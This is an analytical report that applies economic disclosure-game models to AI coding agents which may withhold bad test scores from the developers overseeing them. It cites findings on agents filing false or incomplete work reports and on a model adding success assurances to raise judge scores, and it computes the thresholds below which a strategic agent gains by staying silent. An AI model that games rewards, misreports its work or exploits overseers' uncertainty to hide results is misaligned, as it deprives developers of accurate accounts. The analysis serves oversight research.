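# Withholding by AI systems when overseers cannot tell concealment from ignorance

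## Why silence normally gives bad news away

An AI system can mislead people without writing anything false by leaving something out. Withholding is silence from a party that has something to report. How much harm it does depends largely on whether readers of the system's reports can tell it apart from the silence of a system with nothing to report.

Economists have studied the same problem for over forty years, mostly with sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. They model it as a disclosure game, in which a sender who may hold information chooses what to report, and a receiver reads the report, forms an estimate and acts on it. When the sender is an AI system, the receiver is its overseer. The earliest result about these games is that, under certain conditions, the sender cannot hide bad news by staying silent, because the overseer takes silence as a sign of it. Most later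 work is about what happens when one of these conditions fails.

### A coding agent and a test score

In a simple example, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision) hands a finished module to a developer. The agent may or may not have first run a test that yields a score x between 0 and 1, such as the share of difficult inputs the module handles correctly. The agent wrote the test, so the developer has no copy unless the agent supplies one. The agent gains when the developer's estimate of x is higher. It can attach the score or leave it out.

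This situation is common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe developers who hand off a task and don't follow the agent's steps, so its report becomes their main account of what happened.

The score is hard evidence, which means the developer can check it by running the test once the agent shows it. The agent is also a truthful-only sender, which means it may stay silent about its evidence but cannot say anything false about it. Real agents can make false claims. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%) of the 435 work reports they sampled. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark that has coding agents build and improve other agents, the records of the work contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted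 failure or partial completion.

Truthfulness is a modelling assumption, but there are decent reasons for making it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, ruled out lying because he wanted to know what a duty to disclose would add to a ban on lying. He also noted that where checking is free, an honest seller will guarantee any claim, and buyers will treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. Much the same applies to a score reported without the test file. There is also a practical reason. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares the checkable claims in a report with the agent's records, and it scores 93.06% on macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure. A detector of that kind has no claim to check when the report never mentions the test.

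An agent can "gain" in this game without having anything like a human wish to look good. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count something as an agent, roughly, if it would behave differently once its actions had different effects. Such an agent would learn to leave bad scores out of its reports if training rewarded leaving them out, and to include them if training rewarded including them. Yang and colleagues describe a model in the Qwen-AgentWorld project that was trained to predict the output of software tools. It began inserting assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its marks from an AI judge without making the predictions any more accurate. A reward that increased with such assurances is enough to explain why the model added them. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models also withhold evidence in response to reward.

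### How silence unravels

Assume for now that the developer knows the agent ran the test. Suppose there are five possible scores, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, all equally likely. If the agent attaches its score x, the developer's estimate is x. If it attaches nothing, the developer has to estimate x from the silence alone. That estimate is the value of silence.

If the agent stayed silent whatever its score, silence would carry no information, and the developer would estimate 0.5, the average of all five scores. But an agent with a score of 1 can raise the estimate to 1 by showing it, so it does. The developer can work this out too, and rules out 1 when the agent is silent. The average of the remaining four scores is 0.375. An agent with a score of 0.75 then does better by showing it, which lowers the estimate for silence again.

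| Scores that might lie behind silence | Value of silence | What the best of them would get if shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the agent gets 0 whether or not it speaks. The developer learns the score in every case. Economists call this chain of inference unraveling, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes it in the same order, from the best seller down. The rows are steps in an argument, with no time passing or messages exchanged between them. An agent with a score of 0.25 that anticipates the whole chain attaches its score immediately.

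The argument works because the best member of any mixed group scores above the group's average, so the members of a group with different scores cannot all stay silent. The same holds when the score x can take any value. Smith gives a short proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose that agents with scores below some threshold t stay silent and the rest disclose. An agent at the threshold must be indifferent between silence and disclosure, so t must equal the average of the scores below it. This is possible only if t is at the bottom of the range. For example, if all scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average below t is t/2, which equals t only when t is zero.

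A vague statement hides bad news no better than silence does. Grossman's example is a seller of closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. The buyer always assumes the worst quality consistent with the statement. A coding agent that reports "at least 0.5" therefore gets credit for exactly 0.5.

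Grossman also showed that silence can give bad news away without competition or a track record. His seller is a monopolist who deals with the buyer only once. A developer trying a newly released model has no history with it either. To infer bad news from the model's silence, the developer only has to understand which scores are possible and what the model gains from a high estimate.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with many pieces of data, who may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. His proof is different. The salesman can always disclose everything, so for every possible set of data, the report he chooses must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so these estimates, which are never too low, cannot be too high either.

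Milgrom's game has another stable outcome, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. Milgrom rules it out by requiring the buyer to act on any evidence that arrives. Developers seem likely to meet this requirement, since few people would disregard a test result that they can rerun.

### What the argument assumes

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unraveling and note that disclosure in many real markets is incomplete. Some of the eight concern competing sellers or differences among buyers and do not arise with one agent and one developer. With a condition from Milgrom added, the ones that matter here are these:

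- The score is a single number, and a higher estimate is always worth something to the agent.
- Showing the score costs nothing.
- The developer can take in everything that the agent shows.
- The developer knows which scores are possible and how likely each one is, and draws the right conclusion from silence.
- The agent has the score, and the developer knows that it does.

Each of these can fail. The best-known case is when disclosure is costly, and Grossman warned that his result does not hold then. In Smith's version, the agent discloses only if its score exceeds the value of silence by more than the cost of disclosing. If all scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the cost is 0.05, the agent hides scores below 0.1. Disclosure costs matter a good deal for a company whose disclosure would help its competitors, but probably little for a coding agent, which can attach a number to a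 report with almost no effort.

Limited attention lets more bad news stay hidden. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the seller's many observations, and found an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. Suppose an agent has run forty tests and reports its best three because the developer will read only three results. The developer correctly infers that the other thirty-seven went no better than the worst of those three, but never learns how bad they were.

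Unraveling depends on what the sender wants. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies senders who never strictly gain by revealing everything. For example, if a buyer proves to a monopolist exactly how much a product is worth to her, the monopolist will charge her that price. Such games have many possible outcomes, ranging from full disclosure, as in unraveling, to none. An agent would be in a similar position if proving its high scores brought it no extra credit. The coding example avoids this by assuming that a higher estimate is always better for the agent.

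From here on, this report drops only the last assumption on the list. Grossman stated openly that his buyers "also know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box." Milgrom was franker about how strong the assumption is, writing that his model in effect lets the buyer verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He suggested relaxing it by making the number of observations random and impossible to verify, but did not pursue the idea. Four years later, Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold facts whose release would not hurt their firms' earnings. One of his answers was that shareholders may not know whether a manager has any news, so they cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

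The assumption is more natural in some cases than in others. Smith contrasts company earnings, about which a manager surely knows something, with drug trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders cannot predict. The coding agent's test is closer to the drug trial. Agents skip some tests, for reasons such as a missing dependency or a lack of time, so a developer who sees no score has to allow that the agent may have skipped the test or may have withheld the result. An agent that ran no test can say so, but it has no file to attach as proof, so the example allows only two reports, the score or silence. The probability that the agent is informed is q, and everything up to this point assumed q = 1.

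### What it means for a system to have known

"Informed" has a clear enough meaning for a seller of apples, but it has at least three meanings for an AI system, and q can be high under one and low under another.

A system's weights, the numbers fixed by training, may contain recoverable information. Suppose the agent's module uses a library with a known fault, and the agent's training data included a description of it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much of such knowledge models fail to express. They put about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book, to three small open models, and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any method based on the models' output probabilities, by a relative 40% on average, with a range from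 14% for one model to 57% for another. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. It would be odd to call this withholding, because the disclosure game is about choosing between reporting and staying silent, and a model that practically never generates the answer has no real choice.

The information may instead be in the system's context, the text it is working from, which includes the results its tools return. An agent that has run a test and has the score in front of it is in this position. *AgentSWE* describes a real case in which a coding agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash left four regressions, cases where performance had got worse, out of its final report, although it had recorded them for the version it delivered. The omission made the work look better. But the report also said that two tasks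 had stayed at zero in every round, when the agent's own record had one of them at 36 and 22, and this error made the work look worse. Carelessness explains the two mistakes at least as well as strategy does.

Finally, a system may work something out internally during the task without writing it down. While producing the module, the agent's computation might come to represent that a loop will fail on empty input, even though the agent runs no test and mentions no problem.

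The disclosure game fits the case of the test result best. A score in a tool's output is hard evidence that the agent could have attached, and a stored record of the session can later show whether the score was there. The agent has no comparable document to hand over for a fact in its weights or a conclusion reached only in its internal activity. To find out whether such knowledge existed, an overseer needs an internal readout, which measures the model's internal activity without relying on its answers. The overseer also has to trust that the readout picks up something the system could have reported.

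## The equilibrium in which informed senders hide bad news

Suppose coding agents run the test of difficult inputs on three out of four hand-offs, so q = 0.75. Developers know this rate but cannot see which hand-offs were tested. When q was 1, they could infer every score, but now their chain of inference stops partway.

The five scores are again equally likely. A silent agent may have run no test, in which case the developer's best estimate is the overall average, 0.5. This possibility keeps the developer's estimate after silence higher than it was before.

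| Scores that informed agents withhold | Value of silence, q = 1 | Value of silence, q = 0.75 | Best withheld score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.412 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.339 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.295 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.313 | 0 |

The 0.295 in the fourth row is the average over all silent hand-offs. Out of 100 hand-offs, the agent ran no test in 25, and those modules average 0.5. In 30 more, the agent holds a score of 0 or 0.25, and those average 0.125. The average over all 55 is 0.295. An agent with a score of 0.25 would therefore lower the developer's estimate by showing it, so it stays silent and the chain ends. The last row is not stable at q = 0.75, because if only agents with a score of 0 stayed silent, the developer's estimate after silence would be 0.313, and agents with 0.25 would stay silent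 too.

So the developer cannot tell agents with the two worst scores from agents that ran no test, even though it knows that agents hide bad scores.

### The rules of the game

Dye's model of managers and shareholders has this structure. Put in terms of the coding agent, and with scores that can take any value in a range, it runs as follows:

1. Chance fixes the module's score x. The developer knows how likely each score is, and the average of all possible scores is μ.
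2. With probability q the agent learns x and holds the evidence. This probability is the same for good and bad modules.
3. An informed agent attaches the score or stays silent. An ignorant agent can only stay silent.
4. The developer forms an estimate of x, and the agent's payoff is that estimate.

Both sides know this, including q. In equilibrium, the agent does as well as it can given how the developer interprets silence, and the developer interprets silence correctly given what the agent does. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) set up the single-sender game in the same way in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, except that their sender's evidence is a probability that some statement is true.

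This equilibrium depends mainly on the ignorant agent being unable to prove that it ran no test. If it could, every ignorant agent would do so to get an estimate of μ, and only informed agents would remain silent. They would then disclose their scores through the same unraveling as before. Merely saying that it ran no test does not help the ignorant agent if an agent with a bad score could say the same. Kartik and colleagues note that such unverifiable claims have no influence in equilibrium.

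Smith points out that the same model also fits a manager who knows something but has no credible way to convey it. A coding agent whose internal activity represents a bug, but which has no test result to attach, would likewise count as "ignorant" in this model. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) makes the equivalence formal by treating ignorance as an infinite cost of disclosure that only some senders face.

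### Why there is a threshold

Every silent agent looks the same to the developer, so the developer forms the same estimate each time. An informed agent therefore gets a fixed value from silence and x from disclosure. It does best to disclose if x is above the value of silence and to withhold if x is below it. This holds whatever the developer believes about silence, so every equilibrium has a threshold t.

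The value of silence in turn depends on t. Let F(t) be the share of scores below t, and m(t) the average of those scores. Silent agents come from two groups. A fraction 1 − q of all agents is ignorant, with modules that average μ. A further fraction qF(t) is withholding, with modules that average m(t). The value of silence, V(t), is the average over both groups, each counted by its size:

V(t) = [(1 − q)μ + qF(t)m(t)] / [1 − q + qF(t)]

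For an equilibrium the two calculations have to agree. Suppose all scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely, q is 0.75, and the developer believes that agents withhold everything below 0.5. The formula then gives a value of silence of 0.35. But an agent with a score of 0.4 would do better to show it, so agents would not behave as the developer believes. If the developer instead believes that agents withhold only scores below 0.2, the formula happens to give 0.35 again, and now an agent with a score of 0.3 would rather keep quiet. The belief is correct only when the threshold equals the value of silence:

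t = V(t)

This condition rules out both full disclosure and full withholding. If every informed agent disclosed, silence would come only from ignorance and would be worth μ, so agents with below-average scores would hide them. If every agent withheld everything, silence would again be worth μ, and agents with above-average scores would disclose them. Smith adds that t must lie below μ, because V(t) mixes μ with the lower average m(t). An agent with an average score therefore discloses it, as do some agents with scores slightly below average.

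### Why there is only one

Multiplying out the condition t = V(t) and collecting terms gives

(1 − q)(μ − t) = qF(t)(t − m(t))

The left side is the chance that an agent is ignorant, times the amount by which silence is worth less than the average score. On the right, F(t)(t − m(t)) is the average shortfall of informed agents' scores below t, counting scores above t as zero shortfall. As t rises, the left side falls and the right side rises. The left side is larger at the lowest possible score, but at μ it is zero and the right side is positive. The two sides are therefore equal at exactly one point in between, so there is exactly one equilibrium.

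Jung and Kwon (1988) derived this equation in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* using integration by parts, and wrote the shortfall as the area under F up to t.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, hold that Dye had already established a unique threshold for well-behaved distributions. On their reading, he aimed to show that silence can survive in equilibrium, not to explain why thresholds differ between firms. Jung and Kwon's equation makes such comparisons possible because q appears in it separately from the distribution of scores. They used it to show, among other things, that the threshold falls as q rises. Neither paper explains where q comes from. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski point out that Dye gave the market a belief about q without explaining how the market arrived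 at it. This is a real difficulty when a coding agent is newly released and has no record of how often it runs its own tests.

Bertomeu and colleagues prove, with hardly any algebra, that silence has the same value in every equilibrium. Suppose silence were worth more in one equilibrium than in another. Every ignorant agent would get a higher estimate in the first. No informed agent would get a lower one, because each gets its own score or the value of silence, whichever is higher. The average estimate over all agents would therefore be higher in the first equilibrium. But the developer is right on average in any equilibrium, so the average estimate is μ in both, which is a contradiction.

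This proof also holds when the chance of being informed depends on the score. That seems useful for coding agents, since a badly broken module may crash before the test can finish. Ignorant agents would then have worse modules than average, so the formula for V(t) would need their lower average score in place of μ, but there would still be only one equilibrium.

These games have a unique equilibrium less often than one might expect. Uniqueness can fail as soon as disclosure has a cost. Bertomeu and colleagues construct a case in which every firm has information and must pay a fixed cost of 3 to disclose it. They find three equilibria, in which the self-consistent value assigned to silence is about 2.9, 3.7 and 5.8. In the middle equilibrium, a higher cost leads to more disclosure.

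They also raise a more awkward problem for Dye's result. Suppose an ignorant sender can publicly destroy something worth μ to it. In one equilibrium, every ignorant sender does this, the receiver takes the waste as a sign of ignorance and estimates μ, and every informed sender discloses. An informed sender with a bad score gains nothing by imitating the waste, because it would lose at least as much as it gained from the higher estimate. Ignorant senders end up with a net payoff of zero, well below what they would get by staying silent in Dye's equilibrium. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that senders would settle on an outcome that requires so much waste, and it is hard to think of a coding agent that could do anything similar. Still, the example shows that Dye's equilibrium depends on ignorant senders having few ways to set themselves apart.

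Asking a second agent does not make either agent more forthcoming. Kartik and colleagues consider two senders whose evidence is independent given the truth, and find that without costs each uses the same threshold it would use alone. Each wants the best estimate its own report can produce, whatever the other reports. The developer still learns more from two reports than from one. The result requires independent evidence, so it would not apply to two agents that had run the same test.

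### Why silence looks as bad as it can

The equilibrium threshold has another property, which is easiest to see in numbers. With all scores between 0 and 1 equally likely and q = 0.75, the formula for V(t) gives these values of silence:

| Threshold that the developer expects | Value of silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.396 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.413 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

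The value of silence is lowest at a threshold of 1/3, which is also the only threshold that equals its own value of silence. The two coincide because raising the threshold slightly adds some agents with scores of about t to the silent group. If t is below the group's average, they pull the average down, and if t is above it, they pull it up. V(t) therefore falls while t is below V(t) and rises afterwards, so it is lowest where the two are equal. Kartik and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 1 by showing that the slope of V(t) always has the same sign as t − V(t). Their Proposition 1 uses this to prove that the equilibrium is unique when neither disclosure nor concealment has a cost. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, compare it to the standard fact that the cost of producing one more unit equals the average cost where average cost is lowest.

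Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What But also When*, credit this minimum principle to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011). The principle also applies to rules that are not thresholds. If an agent hid only scores between 0.4 and 0.6, a developer who knew the rule would still value silence at more than 1/3. DeMarzo and colleagues explain that any rule other than the equilibrium one either removes some scores below the equilibrium value from the silent group or adds some above it, and both changes raise the group's average.

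They regard the principle as a generalisation of unraveling, in which the developer assumes that a silent agent has the worst possible score. When q is less than 1, some silent agents are always ignorant, so the developer cannot reasonably assume that. The score it assigns to silence in equilibrium is still the lowest that any rule the agent might follow could justify. A sceptical developer would have no grounds for marking silent agents down further, say to 0.2, because no pattern of withholding could bring the silent group's average that low.

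### The uniform case worked through

When all scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the threshold has a simple formula. Here μ is 1/2, F(t) is t and m(t) is t/2, so Jung and Kwon's equation becomes

(1 − q)(1/2 − t) = qt²/2

Doubling both sides gives (1 − q)(1 − 2t) = qt². Adding (1 − q)t² to each side turns the left into a multiple of a square and the right into t² alone:

(1 − q)(1 − t)² = t²

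Let s be the square root of 1 − q. Taking square roots gives s(1 − t) = t, and therefore

t = s/(1 + s)

With q = 0.75, s is 0.5 and t is 1/3. The agent shows any score above 1/3 and hides any score below it.

The probability that the developer receives no score is 1 − q + qt, which simplifies to s. When q is 0.75, this probability is one half. Out of 120 hand-offs, the agent runs the test on 90, reporting the score for 60 and withholding it for 30. It doesn't run the test on the remaining 30 hand-offs. A developer who receives no score should therefore put the chance that the agent is hiding one at one half, even though the agent runs the test on three quarters of all hand-offs.

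The same formula works for any range of equally likely scores, with t a fraction s/(1 + s) of the way up. Suppose a newer agent writes much better code, with scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. With q still at 0.75, it withholds scores below about 0.667. Those scores would have been good news from the older agent. When the newer agent has a score, it withholds it a third of the time, just as the older agent did. Smith proves that for normally distributed scores, too, neither the mean nor the spread affects the probability of disclosure. An agent that does better work is therefore no more likely to disclose its test results, if q is the same and developers know how good the agent is.

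The level of the threshold does depend on the distribution. According to Smith's account of Jung and Kwon's results, the threshold never falls when the distribution shifts towards higher scores, or when the spread narrows and the average stays the same. If scores range evenly from 0.25 to 0.75, for example, the average is still 0.5 but the threshold rises from 0.333 to about 0.417. Very low scores are less likely, so the developer lowers its estimate less in response to silence.

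Jung and Kwon also considered investors who learn some bad news from another source after a manager has kept quiet. The manager may then disclose what they know to show that things are not as bad as investors fear, which reveals that they had withheld it. In the coding example, suppose an agent is withholding a score of 0.2, and the developer learns from another source that the module scores no better than 0.25. All agents with such modules were silent, whether or not they had run the test, so the developer still puts q at 0.75. But the possible scores now run from 0 to 0.25, and the threshold drops to about 0.083. The agent's score is now above the threshold, so the agent gains by disclosing it, even though this proves to the developer that the agent had withheld it.

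### Who gains and who loses

If the developer could instead see whether the agent ran the test, informed agents could not pretend to be ignorant. Each informed agent would get an estimate equal to its score, and each ignorant agent would get the average, 0.5.

When the developer cannot tell ignorance from withholding, an ignorant agent gets an estimate of only 1/3 and so loses 1/6. An agent that discloses its score gets the same estimate as before. An agent that withholds gets 1/3 instead of its true score. The withheld scores average 1/6, so withholding agents gain 1/6 on average, and those with a score of zero gain the most, 1/3. In the 120 hand-offs, the 30 withholding agents gain a total of 5 points, which equals the total loss of the 30 ignorant agents.

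Averaged over all informed agents, including those that disclose, the gain is 1/18. Weighted by the chances of being informed and ignorant, the two sides balance:

0.75 × 1/18 = 0.25 × 1/6 = 1/24

The loss of ignorant agents, weighted by 1 − q, equals the gain of informed agents, weighted by q, for any distribution and any q. This is because the two quantities are the left and right sides of Jung and Kwon's equation. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski read the equation in much the same way, as a balance between an expected downgrade and an expected upgrade.

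On average, a coding agent that ran no test and has nothing to hide gets less credit than its work deserves, while an agent that hides bad results gets more. This happens even though no agent makes a false statement and the developer makes no mistake.

### In what sense withholding pays

An agent with a score of 0.1 gets an estimate of 1/3 if it says nothing and 0.1 if it reports, so it does better by withholding the score. But as DeMarzo and colleagues observe, an agent would gain nothing on average from being able to conceal if it chose its policy before knowing whether it would run the test or what the result would be. The developer's estimates are correct on average, so the agent's average payoff would be 0.5 whether its policy was to hide bad scores or to disclose all scores.

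An agent withholds anyway because the developer sees the silence but not the policy behind it. Suppose developers at first take silence to mean that no test took place, and so estimate 0.5 for every silent hand-off. Agents that hide all scores below 0.5 then get an average estimate of 0.594, well above their modules' true average of 0.5. Once developers realize that agents are doing this, they lower their estimate for silence to 0.35, and the average estimate returns to 0.5. Agents then do better by showing scores between 0.35 and 0.5, and the process settles only when the threshold and the estimate for silence are both 1/3. At that point, an agent can't gain by secretly changing its policy.

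The same logic makes a promise of full disclosure hard to keep. If developers believed the promise, they would again value silence at 0.5, and the next agent with a low score would do better by breaking the promise. A grader that treats a missing score as average news will reward withholding during training, even if it is not gullible about what agents write.

These calculations assume that the agent's payoff rises linearly with the developer's estimate. Bertomeu and colleagues note that their proofs also hold for a risk-averse sender, once its payoffs are written in terms of utility. The threshold does not change, because an agent still discloses exactly when its score exceeds the value of silence. But the gains and losses would no longer balance in utility, and a risk-averse sender could value the floor that silence puts under the developer's estimate.

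The developer's estimates are right on average but less accurate than they would be if every informed agent disclosed. DeMarzo and colleagues measure this loss by the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth. In the uniform case with q = 0.75, this error would be 1/48, or about 0.021, under full disclosure. Withholding raises it by 78%, to 1/27, or about 0.037. With no reports at all, it would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The reports that arrive therefore still help, but withholding removes a good part of the benefit that full disclosure would provide. All of the error comes from the silent hand-offs, where the developer estimates 1/3 for two groups of modules whose true averages are 1/2 and 1/6.

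The loss may be larger when the agent also designs the test, as the coding agent here does. DeMarzo and colleagues show that a sender who secretly picks from several tests will choose the one for which silence would be worth least. That favours tests that are accurate and rarely fail to give a result, which suits the developer. But the value of silence depends only on what the agent hides. A crude test that reports only whether the module scores above 1/3 gives the same value of silence as one that reports the full score, so the agent will choose the crude test if it is even slightly easier to run.

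With that pass mark, and the same chance of getting a result, the developer's average squared error rises to about 0.056. If the developer requires a pass mark of 0.5, the error falls to about 0.046, even though more agents stay silent. Modules that would have barely passed under the lower mark are now in the silent group, and the developer's estimate for that group is closer to their true quality than its estimate for a pass would have been.

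## How the overseer's confidence changes what is withheld

The worked examples so far set q at 0.75. Suppose instead that coding agents run the test on nine hand-offs out of ten, and developers know this, so q is 0.9. In the five-score example, agents with a score of 0.25 stayed silent when q was 0.75, because silence was worth 0.295. When q is 0.9, silence would be worth only 0.207 if these agents withheld their scores, so they show them. Only agents with a score of zero still withhold, which makes silence worth 0.179.

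### Why a higher q lowers the threshold

Jung and Kwon showed that a higher q lowers the threshold. Kartik and colleagues explain this by holding fixed the threshold that the developer expects. If q goes up, a silent agent is more likely to be withholding. Withheld scores are below average, so silence is worth less, and an agent at the old threshold now does better by disclosing. The threshold drops until it equals the value of silence again.

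The same thing is visible in Jung and Kwon's equation once q is on one side only, as Gietzmann and Ostaszewski write it:

[(1 − q)/q] × (μ − t) = F(t)(t − m(t))

The fraction on the left is the odds against the agent being informed. These are 1 to 1 when q is 0.5, 1 to 9 when q is 0.9, and 1 to 99 when q is 0.99. As the odds fall, the left side shrinks, so t must fall to make the two sides equal again.

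Extra tests make silence look worse only when the module scores above the threshold. If an agent runs a test it would otherwise have skipped and the score is below the threshold, it says nothing, just as it would have without the test, so the set of unreported modules stays the same. If the score is above the threshold, the agent reports it, and a module of better than average quality leaves that set.

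Suppose scores are again evenly spread between 0 and 1, and q starts at 0.5. New tooling then lets the test finish on every module that scores below 0.5, while half of the better modules still go untested. Overall, q rises to 0.75, but the threshold barely moves, from 0.414 to 0.411. If the extra tests had been spread evenly across good and bad modules, the threshold would have dropped to 0.333.

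### The uniform case at four values of q

The table below applies the formula t = s/(1 + s) to four values of q, where s is the square root of 1 − q. The chance that a hand-off involves a withheld score is qt = s(1 − s). Since a share s of all hand-offs is silent, withholding accounts for a share 1 − s of the silences. These figures, like the other worked figures in this section, are original calculations from the uniform model.

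| q | Threshold | Chance that a score is withheld | Share of silences that are withholding | Credit lost by an ignorant agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.207 | 0.29 | 0.086 |
| 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 0.216 | 0.68 | 0.260 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.409 |

As q rises, withholding first becomes more common, then rarer. Between q = 0.5 and q = 0.75, agents hide a smaller share of the scores they have, but they have many more scores to hide. Withheld scores therefore rise from about 21 to 25 per 100 hand-offs, the model's maximum. An auditor who counted withheld scores before and after this change might conclude that agents had become more secretive, even though agents with a score had become more likely to report it.

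The count is also a poor guide to harm. The developer's average squared error falls at every step in the table, from 0.057 to 0.037, 0.019 and 0.003. Kartik and colleagues likewise find that, with any single sender, the receiver is at least as well off when the sender is more likely to be informed. They find an exception when there are two senders and disclosure has a cost for both. A higher q for one sender can then lead the other to disclose less, and the receiver can end up worse off. The other sender expects the first one's report to correct part of the receiver's low opinion, so it has less reason to bear the cost of disclosing.

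The threshold falls faster as the overseer gets closer to certain that the agent ran the test. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the threshold by 0.174, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the threshold by a further 0.149. Even at 0.99, an agent can hide the worst 9% of its scores. To lower the threshold to 0.01, developers would have to know that agents skip the test on no more than about one hand-off in 9,800.

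This is because the threshold t shrinks only in proportion to the square root of 1 − q, the chance of ignorance. When t is small, the share of scores below it is proportional to t, and so is their average shortfall from t. The right side of Jung and Kwon's equation is the product of the two, so it shrinks in proportion to t squared, while the left side shrinks in proportion to 1 − q. Reducing the threshold to a tenth of its value therefore requires reducing the chance of ignorance to roughly a hundredth.

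How slowly the threshold falls depends on how common very bad modules are. Suppose they are rare, with the likelihood of each score proportional to the score itself. The average module then scores 0.667, and the threshold is still 0.236 at q = 0.99. If a fair number of modules score exactly zero, the value of silence falls much faster. With the five equally likely scores, it is only 0.024 at q = 0.99. Doubt about what an agent knows therefore protects a silent agent most where serious failures are rare, and those may be the cases developers most want to hear about.

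A confident overseer also undervalues the work of agents that are honestly ignorant. At q = 0.99, one silent agent in ten ran no test, perhaps because of a missing dependency. Its module is worth 0.5 on average, but the developer values it at 0.091. That estimate is reasonable because the other nine silent agents are hiding a bad score.

As q rises, each ignorant agent loses more, but there are fewer of them, so their total loss eventually falls. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski note that (1 − q)(μ − t), the loss of ignorant agents weighted by how common they are, has a single peak as q varies. In the uniform case, the peak is at a q of about 0.62.

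### When the overseer's belief is wrong

All of this assumes that the developer's belief about q is correct. If it is wrong, the threshold still depends on that belief and not on the true q, because the value of silence depends on what the developer believes. The true q determines how good the silent modules actually are.

| Developer's belief about q | True q | Estimate after silence | True average of silent modules | Average squared error |
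|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.414 | 0.214 | 0.024 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.462 | 0.125 |

If a developer believes that an agent is informed with probability 0.5 when the true probability is 0.99, the developer will think that 29% of silent agents are hiding something, but about 98% are. Agents benefit from this mistake. If the developer's belief were correct, an agent would gain nothing on average from being able to conceal, but here the developer's estimates average 0.584 for modules that average 0.5.

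The opposite mistake is worse for the developer, at least by average squared error. A developer who believes 0.99 when the truth is 0.5 takes 90% of silences for withholding, when the true figure is about 8%. The average squared error is then 0.125, compared with 0.083 for a developer who ignored every report and always guessed 0.5. A developer who overestimates what agents know by enough would therefore be better off not reading their reports. Squared error counts overestimates and underestimates alike, though. If shipping a broken module does far more harm than rechecking a good one, too little suspicion could easily be the worse error.

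Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, separates the receiver's belief from the truth in a much more general setting, where a sender may hold many pieces of evidence and show any permitted part of them. He proves that, whatever evidence the sender has, the sender does at least as well when the receiver thinks it has less. For the coding agent, "less" means that each possible score becomes less likely relative to having no score, regardless of how likely the scores are relative to one another. As an illustration, he cites research finding that jurors who knew more about forensic science were less likely to convict on the same evidence. Such jurors presumably expect more evidence from a prosecutor, and so draw stronger conclusions when it is missing.

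When an agent can run several tests, his condition requires more than an increase in the expected number of tests. Suppose a developer used to think that zero, one and two tests were equally likely, and now puts them at 10%, 50% and 40%. The developer expects more tests than before, but an agent that shows one result is now less likely to be withholding another, because two tests have become less likely relative to one. The developer may therefore judge a single good result more favorably than before. Rappoport shows that for silence and partial reports to look worse in every case, every larger number of tests has to become more likely relative to every smaller number.

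When an overseer trusts an agent to be candid, a strategic agent can withhold more, just as it can when q is low. Rappoport proves that a strategic sender does better when the receiver thinks it more likely to be an honest type that reveals everything it has. Suppose q is 0.75 and the developer believes that half of all agents report every score. Those agents are silent only when they ran no test, so silence is weaker evidence of concealment, and the other half now hide scores up to 0.387 instead of 0.333. Lowering q to 0.6 would raise the threshold by the same amount. Training most agents to report fully would therefore let the remaining ones hide more, unless developers could tell them apart.

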